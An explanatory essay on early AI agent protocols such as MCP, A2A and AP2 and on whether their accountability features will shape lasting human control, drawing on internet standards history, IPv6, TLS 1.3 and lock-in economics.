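# Early standards for AI agents and their lasting effect on human control

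## What agent standards are and why they may matter for human control

Agent standards are shared technical rules that AI agents use to connect to software, deal with one another, identify themselves, get permission and pay for things. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as calling software or buying goods, for a person or organisation, called its principal. The rules take the form of protocols, which are published sets of rules for how two pieces of software exchange messages. A protocol becomes a standard when many parties use it, whether or not a formal body has adopted it. A small number of firms and consortia have written most of the agent protocols now in use, nearly all of them since late 2024.

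Some choices in these protocols concern human authority. A payment protocol can require the buyer's own signature or accept the agent's. A protocol for handing over tasks can carry the name of the person who gave the original order, or drop it at the first handover. Accountability hooks are features that require or record a human decision, or that name a responsible person or organisation. It is plausible that early choices about these hooks will shape how much control people keep over agents, but this rests on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

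### One trip, six layers

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and three hotel nights there, for at most £700 in total.

The agent first needs tools to find a free weekend in the traveller's calendar and search an airline's fares. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, says that every new data source at the time needed its own custom connector. With N AI applications and M tools, developers faced up to N × M connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) cuts that to roughly N + M, because each application and each tool needs to support only one protocol. For 10 applications and 50 tools, that means about 60 pieces of work instead of up to 500. The calendar company runs an MCP server, a program that lists what the calendar can do, and an MCP client inside the agent's application calls that server.

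The hotel chain has its own agent, so the traveller's agent must talk to it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), described in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), covers this case. The hotel's agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file describing what it can do. The traveller's agent reads the card, sends a task, follows its progress and receives a result. The hotel's agent never has to reveal its plans, tools or prompts. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this appeals to companies that want to cooperate without exposing their systems, but also makes errors harder to trace and liability harder to assign.

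Identity comes next. When software the airline has never dealt with requests a seat, the airline may want to know which agent it is, which company runs it, and which customer it acts for. A protocol can establish one of these facts without the others. The most downloaded identity scheme for agents, Web Bot Auth from the internet company Cloudflare, shows a website which agent is making a request. As Edwards (2026) points out in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, it does not show who the agent acts for or what that person allowed.

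The traveller also wants to limit the agent's permissions, so that it can read the calendar but not delete anything in it. Delegation means passing limited authority like this from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. It gets harder as the chain grows. If the hotel's agent asks a taxi firm's agent to arrange a transfer, the taxi firm's systems receive a request two steps removed from the traveller. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks of the permission attached to such a request, "whose token is it?"

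Then the agent has to pay, but card systems are designed for a human clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of a purchase, or of the conditions for one, that a user has authorised.

Finally, someone has to keep records of what an agent does. If it books the wrong weekend, the traveller, the airline and the bank will each want to know where the mistake arose. An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets an outsider reconstruct who asked for, permitted and carried out an action. The project's documentation, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, says the protocol provides such a trail for every transaction. Xiong and colleagues judge that companies using A2A will need fuller records than that protocol alone guarantees. A company that uses both could therefore have a good record of a payment but a poor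 record of the exchange between agents that led to it.

This division into six follows the jobs in the trip, but other writers divide the field differently. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) has a simpler division into two groups, protocols that connect an agent to tools and data and protocols that connect agents to each other. The layers also overlap in practice. For example, AP2 is available as an extension to A2A, and MCP has its own rules on permission.

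### Signatures, tokens and credentials

Four security concepts recur at every layer.

A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that message. If the traveller's phone signs "flight and hotel, at most £700" and someone later changes the figure to £7,000, the check fails. But a valid signature does not show that the traveller read the text before approving it.

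An access token is a string of characters that software presents, in place of a password, to show that it may use an account. The token's scope lists what the software may do. Under OAuth, the web's usual standard for issuing tokens, the traveller logs in to the calendar company and approves "read events", and the agent receives a token that only allows reading. MCP builds on OAuth, but deployments can get complicated. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes some with several clients, several servers and more than one authorisation server (the system that issues the tokens).

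A verifiable credential is a digital statement, signed by its issuer, that others can check for themselves. An employer could issue one that reads "may book business travel up to £1,000", and the airline could verify it with the employer's public key. The airline can rely on this check only as far as it has reason to trust that key.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation establishes what the requester may do. A hotel clerk authenticates a guest by checking a passport, and authorises the guest to enter room 214 by issuing a key card that opens only that room. An agent can pass one check and fail the other. An airline may be certain that a request comes from a traveller's agent and still not know whether the traveller agreed to a £650 fare. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the passkeys that are replacing passwords, therefore treats the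 two as separate requirements for purchases by agents.

### From November 2024 to December 2026

The main events took about two years.

- **25 November 2024:** Anthropic releases MCP as open source.
- **9 April 2025:** Google announces A2A, with support from more than 50 partner companies. On 23 June it hands the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025), in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, list agent identity and delegated authority among the work still to do.
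- **16 September 2025:** Google releases AP2. The new protocol works with stablecoins, digital coins tied to an ordinary currency, as Weiss (2025), in *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*, reported.
- **9 December 2025:** The Linux Foundation sets up the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic contributes MCP to it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counts more than 10,000 published MCP servers at this point and names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted the protocol.
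- **17 February 2026:** The US standards agency, NIST, launches an initiative on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives it three aims: to support standards that industry leads, to support open-source protocols, and to fund research on agent security and identity. The guidelines that NIST plans are voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).
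- **28 April 2026:** Google contributes AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which also forms a working group on how users delegate actions to agents.
- **28 July 2026:** A new version of MCP appears. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls it a break with the standard as developers had known it.
- **17 August 2026:** A2A moves into the Agentic AI Foundation, which puts it in the same home as MCP, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported.
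- **22 October 2026:** The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announces that it has 305 member organisations.

### What has settled and what has not

Edwards found that by December 2026 the market had largely converged on MCP for tool access and on A2A for communication between agents. The finding deserves some weight because Edwards checked the protocols against public data on downloads and programming activity, as of 19 November, instead of relying on lists of partners. Heavily announced protocols were often not the widely used ones. The same caution applies to the foundation's own figures above, since a published server may have no users and a member organisation may have joined only to follow developments.

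Approaches to identity and delegation have not converged, and Edwards found many competing ones with no clear winner. Edwards runs two companies in the identity business and so has a commercial reason to describe that layer as unsettled, but other sources support the finding. Flanagan (2026), mapping the proposals for authorising agents in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent ones with the same name, AAuth. One has gone to the OpenID Foundation as an input to its work, and the other would extend OAuth. A third effort, on managing the identities of AI systems, is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's core protocols. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* states that service providers cannot reliably validate an agent's identity and have no consistent way to verify what a user intended.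 Google had described both identity and delegation as unfinished in June 2025, so the gap has lasted at least eighteen months.

Even the settled layers have not fully converged, because new protocols keep arriving. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) lists three unrelated protocols that share the initials ACP, along with Agentic Resource Discovery, which appeared in the summer of 2026 and covers how agents find services. A protocol's contents can also change after people have agreed to use it, as the July version of MCP shows.

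The unsettled layers are the ones that most directly affect human authority. An agent can call a calendar through MCP in the same way whether or not anyone has recorded who sent the agent. The rules on identity and delegation determine whether that record exists. So if early choices do have lasting effects, many of the choices that matter most for human control are still open.

### The claim in four steps

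The claim that early agent standards will have a lasting effect on human control is a chain:

1. Design choices differ in how much human authority they build in.
2. The standards that contain those choices become entrenched, so that replacing them is costly.
3. The features that designers built in go on working in everyday use.
4. The result affects who holds control over what agents do.

An entrenched standard could either support or weaken human control, since it could preserve a requirement for human approval or the lack of one.

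The conclusion follows only if all four steps hold, so it can be doubtful even when each step is likely. For illustration, if each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier steps were true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The steps can also hold to different degrees, so a weak step may reduce the effect without removing it.

MCP shows how the first step could fail. Xiong and colleagues observe that the protocol keeps authority with the host application, the program in which the agent runs, and that companies still depend heavily on their own isolation, auditing and approval procedures. If the important decisions about human approval are made in the host, two rival protocols could have quite different specifications and still leave people with much the same authority.

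Entrenchment is the step with the most familiar historical precedents. To show the benefits of a common protocol, Yang and colleagues compare the agent field to the early internet, when incompatible networks could not connect until they had common protocols. Those benefits can also produce lock-in, where users stay with a standard even if a better one exists because switching takes too much money or effort. However, MCP had a major breaking change less than two years after its release, which is some evidence that these standards remain easy to change. It is weak evidence about the future, since the protocol was still young and its own developers made the change.

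A hook can also remain in the specification but stop working in practice. People may approve requests without reading them, and companies may leave optional fields empty. A traveller who signs "any travel, up to £20,000, this year" has given a valid authorisation, but almost nothing the agent does afterwards will conflict with it.

Even hooks that work may have little effect on who is in control. Ownership of the most capable models, or the law on liability, could matter far more than anything in a protocol. Some researchers argue that people could lose influence gradually as AI takes over economic and political work, without ever making a single decision to hand it over. Control could also pass to someone other than the user. Branscombe notes that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services are easy to find, or can be found at all. In the Lisbon case, the traveller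 might sign for every purchase but still choose only among the hotels that a directory's operator had decided to list.

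## How political choices get into technical protocols

The idea that design choices differ in how much human authority they build in is a special case of an older idea, that technical designs distribute power. The internet's protocols are a good test of this older idea because engineers argued about them in public and the results are now visible. The engineers have not agreed on whether protocols are political at all, and *On the Politics of Standards* (ten Oever, Sullivan and Andersdotter, 2017) sets out several competing views.

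Part of the disagreement comes from running together three claims:

- Protocols embody values. Their designers favour some interests over others, whether or not they mean to.
- Protocols constrain conduct. They make some actions easier and others harder or impossible.
- Protocols determine political outcomes. They settle who ends up with power.

A payment protocol with a field for the buyer's signature embodies a value. The protocol constrains behavior only if banks refuse payments without the signature, and it determines the outcome only if buyers then keep control of their spending regardless of what banks, courts and software companies do.

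### The case that designs distribute power

Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a technical design can settle a political dispute much as a law does. The best-known example is the roughly 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, too little for twelve-foot buses. Relying on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses ordered low bridges to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from the public park at Jones Beach.

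Winner thought such effects could occur without a plot. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato-harvesting machine that cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although nobody, as far as Winner knew, had intended to drive out the small growers. For agent standards, the most important part of Winner's argument is that designers have the most freedom when a technology is new and lose it as their choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit.

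Winner made a stronger claim about a few technologies, arguing that the atom bomb, for example, requires a rigid chain of command in any country that owns one. Agent protocols, by contrast, seem to leave the political choice open, because an agent can pay for a hotel with or without its principal's signature.

In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lessig (2000) extended the argument to software. TCP/IP, the internet's basic set of protocols, moves data without checking what it contains or who sent it, which makes online speech hard for governments to control. Lessig warned that this freedom could disappear because companies could add identification on top of these protocols. Much would then depend on the design. One kind of certificate could prove that a visitor is an adult and reveal nothing else. Another, which Lessig called "one-card-shows all",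 would hand over the visitor's name, address, age and citizenship every time. Programmers would build the private kind only if customers or the law gave them a reason to. *Cyberspace's Constitution* (Lessig, 2000) treated such architecture as only one regulator of behaviour, alongside law, social norms and markets.

Network engineers also accepted that no design is neutral, but they drew a different lesson. In *Tussle in Cyberspace*, Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002) used "tussle" for the continuing contest among users, internet providers, governments, copyright holders and others whose interests conflict. They advised designers not to pick the winner, because "rigid designs will be broken" by whoever loses. Designers should instead let the outcome vary from place to place, give each party real choices, and separate the functions that people will fight over from those they will not.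 Domain names lack this separation. A name both locates a machine and expresses a trademark, so lawsuits over brands affect the system for finding computers. The engineers also opposed a single worldwide register of users, preferring a framework that could support many ways of identifying oneself.

Clark and colleagues admitted that this advice has its own bias. They wanted users to be able to choose their own services, and they defended that preference by arguing that choice drives competition.

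Laura DeNardis gave the argument its fullest historical treatment in the book *Protocol Politics* (2009), which grew out of research on IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. In an earlier dissertation, *IPv6* (2006), DeNardis reported that the engineers who selected IPv6 claimed to have kept social considerations out of the decision. Yet by rejecting the main alternative, which came from the International Organization for Standardization and had the backing of most Western European governments, they also left authority over the internet's rules with the existing, largely American, engineering community.

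In Cisco's review of DeNardis's *Protocol Politics*, the consultant Tom Vest called the book important but thought it overreached. He noted that European network operators had begun organising around TCP/IP in 1989, so the contest over network standards was not simply Europe against an American institution. He also argued that DeNardis gave too little weight to technical limits, because code has to run before it can act as law, and some political aims cannot be turned into working code.

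### Hardware numbers in internet addresses

Every device on the internet needs an address. IPv4, the older system, has about 4.3 billion of them. IPv6, which has spread slowly, lengthened each address from 32 bits to 128. The first half of an IPv6 address normally identifies the network, and the second half the device.

The designers of IPv6 wanted a device to make its own address without asking a server or clashing with its neighbours. Network cards already carried a unique number from the factory, so the standard built the second half of the address from that number. A laptop with card number 00-1A-2B-3C-4D-5E would have an address ending in 021A:2BFF:FE3C:4D5E at home, at work and in a hotel, and any website could recognise it in all three places. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a senior committee of internet engineers, noted in its *IPv6 addresses privacy review* that these numbers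 last about as long as the hardware. This allows tracking over years, compared with days for addresses that a server lends out.

The engineers who designed IPv6 addresses made a choice about privacy for the sake of convenience. Commercial and military groups took part in the design of IPv6, but civil-society groups did not. The objections came in 1999, the year Intel also angered privacy campaigners by putting a readable serial number in its Pentium III chip. That October the columnist Frezza (1999) attacked the address design and urged the engineers to fix it before it was too late. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 1999) had already circulated a draft repair on 30 June, and a contributor to TELECOM Digest (1999) remarked that many of the critics seemed not to know about it. The IETF's steering group approved the repair in December 2000 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2000). Under the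 repair, *Privacy Extensions for Stateless Address Autoconfiguration in IPv6*, a device generates identifiers that change over time.

After the approval, the makers of operating systems still had to adopt the extension and turn it on before people got private addresses. According to *The Good the Bad the IPv6* (2011), Mac OS X and Linux were still building addresses from hardware numbers more than ten years later. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *IPv6, New Internet Protocol, Launches with Privacy Questions* (2012) that it was unclear how widely the extension would spread. By December 2014 the Internet Society was describing addresses that changed every day as the normal way people used IPv6, though it promotes IPv6 and was answering alarm in the press, so it had a reason to stress the good news. The IETF did not advise against putting hardware numbers in permanent addresses until 2017, in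 RFC 8064. (RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are the numbered documents in which the internet's engineers publish standards and policies.) Some devices still leak the numbers. A University of Maryland dissertation, *Empirically Evaluating the Security and Privacy Implications of Persistent Network Identifiers*, combined leaked numbers with data on the positions of Wi-Fi access points and located some devices precisely.

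The older system, IPv4, protected privacy partly by accident. Its addresses were scarce, so a household's devices usually shared one, and outsiders could not easily tell them apart. An opinion piece on CircleID accepts that IPv6 can provide the same protection, but objects that the protection then depends on someone's policy, whereas scarcity had imposed it on everyone.

### Wiretapping and mass surveillance

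A 1994 US law required telephone companies to be able to intercept calls for the police, and companies moving calls onto the internet expected to need the same ability. In 1999, engineers working on internet telephony faced the question of whether the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) should design interception into the protocols.

After an open debate by email and at a meeting in Washington, the IETF declined to write wiretapping features into its protocols. Its leaders explained in RFC 2804 (2000) that wiretapping laws differ from country to country, and that an international body was the wrong place to write features for each of them. Such features would also make protocols more complex, and therefore less secure for everyone. The leaders added that existing equipment already offered plenty of ways to tap unencrypted traffic.

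After the IETF refused to add a wiretapping feature to its protocols, others designed ways to intercept calls. Engineers at Cisco, which sold equipment to the telephone companies, published the firm's own interception design in 2004 as RFC 3924. The European standards body ETSI wrote interception standards, and in 2005 US regulators extended the 1994 law to broadband and internet telephone providers. Police could still tap calls, but the IETF's refusal kept wiretapping out of the common protocols, which would have carried it into every country and network.

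In 2000 the IETF declined to help with interception, and it took a more active position after Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of American and British surveillance in 2013. RFC 7258 (2014), by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, set out the new policy that pervasive monitoring is an attack and that working groups should design protocols to make it harder where they can. "Attack" is a technical term here and applies whatever the motive, since a protocol has no means of distinguishing well-meaning eavesdroppers from criminal ones.

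Encryption of web traffic rose steeply in the following years. The policy probably contributed, but much of the increase came from free security certificates and pressure from browser makers.

### TLS 1.3 and the network operators

The TLS protocol encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Older versions allowed a method in which the server's long-term secret key could unlock every session, so anyone who recorded the traffic and later obtained the key could read all of it. Banks and other large firms copied the key to monitoring devices inside their own data centres, which decrypted traffic to look for fraud, intrusions and faults.

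TLS 1.3 removed the key exchange method that let anyone with a server's long-term key decrypt recorded sessions. Each session now depends on temporary keys that the two ends discard afterwards, so neither a thief who steals the long-term key nor a bank's monitoring devices can read old recordings.

In 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, a technology group for American financial firms, asked the IETF's working group to keep the old method. The group refused. Over the next two years other engineers proposed ways to let operators read the traffic again, including one that required the user's software to opt in, but none won enough support. The IETF published TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446 in August 2018. Three months later ETSI published a variant that brought back a long-lived key, which operators could share with their monitoring equipment.

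Both sides could say they were protecting the public, one from eavesdroppers and the other from fraud. A bank can still inspect traffic by keeping records at its own servers, where it sees the traffic unencrypted, or by using ETSI's variant inside its own network. But it can no longer passively decrypt standard TLS 1.3 traffic with a copy of the long-term key, and some firms had to rebuild their monitoring.

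Clark and colleagues foresaw this kind of fight in 2002. They called encryption the ultimate defence against network operators who want to look inside traffic, and they expected some operators to respond by refusing to carry encrypted traffic. A commercial provider that refused would probably lose customers, but a government with a monopoly provider might succeed. In their view, technology could then only force the government to show its policy openly. In 2020, researchers found Chinese censors blocking connections that used an extension to TLS 1.3 to hide the name of the website.

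### Attempts to choose deliberately

Because of these disputes, some engineers and campaigners began asking about values earlier in the design process. In an early draft for a research group on protocols and human rights, Niels ten Oever warned that features of the internet that support rights could degrade if nobody defined and protected them. He and Corinne Cath later wrote the group's main result, RFC 8280 (2017), which turned broad rights into questions for designers, such as whether a protocol exposes personal data, whether it creates a single point of control, and whether someone could use it to censor.

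In RFC 9620 (2024), Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever revised the questions. In one that bears directly on accountability hooks, they ask whether a protocol can help someone who has been harmed seek a remedy without disproportionately damaging other people's privacy. They caution that tying actions to individuals can do such damage.

RFC 8890 (2020), which Mark Nottingham wrote for the IAB, sets out a simpler principle, that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. This gives working groups a tie-breaker, but they still have to work out what users want. In the TLS dispute, a bank's customers had an interest both in private connections and in the bank catching fraud. The principle also conflicts slightly with the advice to avoid picking winners, although Clark and colleagues leaned towards users too.

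RFC 8280 and RFC 9620 are research documents and do not bind a working group the way a technical requirement does. Designers may ignore the questions in them, so the existence of these guidelines is weak evidence that designers apply them. Cath, writing as Cath-Speth (2021), spent three years observing the IETF and drew on 65 interviews to study how its culture and exclusionary working practices affected the reception of human rights values.

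### What the critics dispute

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, re-examined the story of the Long Island bridges and rejected it. The evidence for Moses's intention came from two interviews in the biography, one of them conducted almost half a century after the event. Rules barred buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways throughout the United States, with apparently one exception, so higher bridges would not have let the buses in. There was also a railway to Long Island and a dense network of ordinary roads. Joerges had no doubt that Moses was a "structural racist", like practically everyone in the East Coast establishment, but held that Moses never pursued explicitly racist schemes. In a later preface, *A Baleia e o Reator*, Winner still cited one of the biography's two witnesses.

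If a rule kept the buses out, as the rebuttal holds, the Long Island bridges did not. Joerges concluded more generally that objects get their power from authorisation, meaning the recognised rights and rules that govern their use, and only rarely from their physical form. This fits accountability hooks well, as a signature on a purchase has force only when a bank or a court treats it as binding.

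This argument fits encryption less well. No rule or court order can enable a bank to read an old TLS 1.3 session once both ends have discarded the keys, though a government can still ban the protocol or demand records from either end. Winner's point about permanence also partly holds. A parks commissioner could have quickly repealed the ban on buses, but the low bridges would have remained.

Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei criticized the human rights programme more directly in *Requiem for a Dream* (2019). They argued that engineers cannot secure rights by building them into the internet's architecture, because what people can do online also depends on how companies implement the protocols and how governments act, and because somebody has to decide between rights when they conflict. *The Would-Be Technocracy* (2021) similarly argues that protocols do not determine human rights on their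 own, and that anyone who wants to measure the protocols' effect has to study them in context.

The protocol did not determine the political outcome in any of the three internet cases. The IETF kept wiretapping out of its standards, but governments obtained it elsewhere. Many users waited a decade or more for private addresses after the IETF approved them. When it closed the TLS protocol to passive inspection, operators found another way to inspect traffic.

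Mueller and Badiei's argument weakens the other two claims much less. The IPv6 case makes it hard to deny that protocols embody values, since engineers who were thinking about address clashes made a decision about tracking. The claim that protocols constrain conduct holds only in some cases, depending mostly on what happens by default. Everyone who uses standard TLS 1.3 gets temporary keys, and an operator who wants something else has to choose it deliberately and spend resources on it. The privacy extension for IPv6 constrained nobody until operating system makers switched it on.

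The first step in the chain therefore holds only to a limited extent. Design choices in agent protocols can build in more or less human authority, but an optional hook will probably end up like the IPv6 extension. A hook that makes the receiving system reject unsigned requests would be closer to TLS 1.3, though companies and governments that dislike it would probably still look for ways around it.

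## How early standards become hard to replace

A hook in an agent protocol can have a lasting effect only if the protocol lasts. Economists have studied lock-in since the 1980s, and much of their work starts from a model that W. Brian Arthur set out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in a journal article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

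### A race between two protocols

Suppose companies choose between two agent protocols, A and B, one company at a time, and can't switch later. Half prefer A. Before anyone else has joined, A is worth 10 to these companies and B is worth 8. The other half prefer B by the same margin. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a protocol's value, because it is one more company to do business with. Economists call this gain a network effect.

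The first company takes its favourite. Now suppose that, by chance, more of the early companies happen to prefer A, so that A has 50 adopters and B has 29. The next company prefers B. It would get 10 + 2.9 = 12.9 from B, but 8 + 5 = 13 from A, so it chooses A. In general, a company that prefers B will choose A when

8 + 0.1 × (A's adopters) > 10 + 0.1 × (B's adopters),

which means when A leads by more than 20. From then on every company chooses A, each choice lengthens the lead, and B never gains another adopter. If B had been the one to get more than 20 ahead, B would have won in the same way.

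The order in which companies arrive decides the winner. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats A's lead like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game, rising or falling by one with each arrival. The race ends when either protocol leads by 21, assuming that a company takes its favourite if the two are worth the same. From a level start, each protocol has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the race lasts 441 adopters on average. A sponsor who signs up the first ten companies for A raises A's chance to 31 in 42, or about 74 per cent.

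Reversing the result gets steadily more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 30, a payment of just over 1 would persuade a company that prefers B to choose B. When A leads by 1,000, the payment has to exceed 98. This is the main theoretical reason to think that the same work on agent standards could achieve more now than later.

In this version neither protocol is better overall, and half the companies are disappointed whichever wins. Arthur also showed that the market could settle on the worse of two options. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example in which everyone has the same tastes. Option A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while option B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. With more than 30 adopters B would be the better choice, but nobody adopts it, because each newcomer compares A's current value with B's 4. A protocol that required a signed record of every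 delegation could be in B's position, because it would be a burden at first and useful only once many banks and merchants recognised the records.

These results depend on the network effect continuing to grow. Arthur noted that if the gains from extra adopters level off, two technologies can share the market, and an adapter that let users of A deal with users of B would also weaken the effect. Expectations can instead push the market toward one technology. If companies choose a protocol because they expect it to win, it can win even if they had little reason to expect that.

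### Switching costs, waiting and rigid software

Companies in Arthur's model choose once and never reconsider. Real companies can switch, but they have to rewrite software and retrain staff. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer reviewed the economics of these switching costs together with network effects. They concluded that competition between incompatible networks is unstable and sensitive to chance at first. Later, one network wins and new entrants struggle. They also thought that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, because dominant firms profit from it.

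A group may fail to switch standards even when every member would gain if all of them switched. For example, 100 companies might all use protocol A, which is worth 10 to each company plus 0.1 for each user, so each gets 20. A new protocol is worth 15 plus 0.1 for each user, so each would get 25 if all 100 moved. But the first company to move would get about 15, and a company would not gain by moving until about 25 others had moved, so each has a reason to wait.

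In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner described how a group can stay on an old standard because change has to be gradual and the first companies to switch suffer most from being incompatible with the rest. They called this excess inertia. They found that network effects can also lead a group to abandon an old standard too readily, because companies that switch have no reason to consider that those staying behind lose partners.

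A protocol can also become hard to change when the features meant to allow changes go unused, as Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly explained for the Internet Architecture Board in RFC 9170 (2021). Designers usually include such features, for example a version number or a list of optional extensions. If nobody uses them for years, programmers write software that fails when a new version or extension appears. In the encryption protocol TLS, for instance, a server that received an unfamiliar version number was supposed to answer with the newest version it knew, but many servers dropped the connection. The designers of TLS 1.3 therefore had to leave the old field set to "1.2" and put the real version number elsewhere.

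Thomson and Pauly's remedy is to regularly use the parts of a protocol that were left open for change. Chrome, for instance, puts meaningless random values into its TLS messages so that servers that can't ignore unknown values fail early, while their makers can still fix them. The same problem could affect accountability hooks. If a protocol had an optional field for the responsible person's name and companies left it empty for ten years, some software might reject messages that used it.

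### The dispute over the keyboard

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the layout to attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival layouts were appearing. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the start. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Typists could not easily relearn a keyboard, but manufacturers could change one cheaply, so by 1905 the main rivals were offering QWERTY.

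David thought the market had settled on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard reportedly paid for itself within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the flaws in the Navy study. The Navy measured the two groups differently, and one of its adjustments cut the recorded improvement of the QWERTY typists almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the rival keyboard, apparently ran the experiment himself. In a better-controlled government study in the 1950s, ten typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than matched typists who had extra training on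 QWERTY.

Puffert, who helped David with the original research, accepts that the experiments David relied on were dubious. But he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but presented no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered.

The claim that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard is therefore weak, though early events plausibly helped determine which keyboard became standard. Dubach (2026) goes well beyond this in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, writing that the winner of a protocol war is "almost never the technically superior option".

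Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally that if people can see that one technology will be better in the end, somebody can usually profit by getting the market to adopt it. For example, the owner could sell it below cost to early adopters and raise the price later. This objection is weaker for agent protocols because nobody can charge for an open protocol later, although a sponsor may profit from other products that use it. The objection also concerns efficiency, while human control is partly a question of who benefits. Puffert notes that early events can decide winners and losers even when efficiency is not at issue. A payment protocol could suit merchants, banks and software companies and still give buyers little say over what their agents do.

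### Two slow replacements and a quicker one

The Internet Engineering Task Force published the first specification of IPv6 in December 1995, because the older IPv4 would eventually run out of addresses. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. Even so, Google found in mid-2012 that fewer than 1 per cent of its users reached it over IPv6. The share was about 10 per cent in early 2016 and a little under half in late 2025, thirty years after the specification.

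Farrell and Saloner's account fits this history well. A device with only an IPv6 address cannot talk directly to one with only an IPv4 address, so a network that moved early had to pay to run both systems or translate between them, while most of its partners stayed on IPv4. Households and companies could also put off the change by sharing IPv4 addresses. Adoption was faster where a network could benefit without waiting for others. Some mobile operators, such as Jio in India, had too few IPv4 addresses for their huge numbers of new customers, so they adopted IPv6 quickly.

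The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can reach, has been even harder to repair. A network can announce a route to addresses it has nothing to do with, and BGP itself has no way to check whether the route is valid. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took the site down worldwide.

Engineers have developed two main repairs, and one has spread much further than the other. The first lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Most of the regional address registries began issuing these records in 2011, and by May 2024 the records covered half of the IPv4 routes on the internet, according to a monitor run by NIST. The records protect users only when other networks reject routes that fail the check, but each network that does so adds some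 protection. The second repair, BGPsec, has each network sign the route as it passes it on, so that the whole path can be checked. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2017, and almost nobody has deployed it. BGPsec gives full protection only if every network on the path takes part, so early adopters get very little in return for deploying it.

Replacement can be much quicker. In May 2000, Microsoft, IBM and others published SOAP 1.1, a protocol that lets programs call each other over the web. Although SOAP had powerful sponsors and a growing number of related standards, many developers preferred REST, a looser style that uses the web's ordinary commands. Amazon offered both, and by 2003 its customers made 85 per cent of their requests through the REST version. Google stopped accepting new users for its SOAP search service in 2006. By 2011, roughly three quarters of the services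 in ProgrammableWeb, the main public directory, used REST.

SOAP survives in many banks and government systems, but developers mostly stopped choosing it for new services within about a decade. The main reason is probably that companies and their customers could switch without coordinating. A company could add a REST version next to its SOAP version and let each customer choose. Customers already had to write separate code for each service, so they lost little by using REST for one and SOAP for another.

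How hard agent protocols will be to replace depends partly on whether one company can switch alone. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the example of BGP, which routes traffic between internet networks, and worry that agent protocols will be similar. They argue that a company leaving a common protocol could lose important traffic and might gain nothing until enough others had left too. Harmful or insecure infrastructure could therefore be difficult to remove, so they recommend deciding in advance how to update it. But this is an argument by analogy, and MCP in particular has something in common with SOAP, because a calendar company can offer MCP and a rival protocol side by side.

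### How far the agent protocols have spread

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July that its main software libraries were getting nearly half a billion downloads a month. On the same day, Anthropic put the figure at over 400 million, four times as high as at the start of the year. A company's automated systems may download the same library every time they rebuild a program, so neither number is a count of users.

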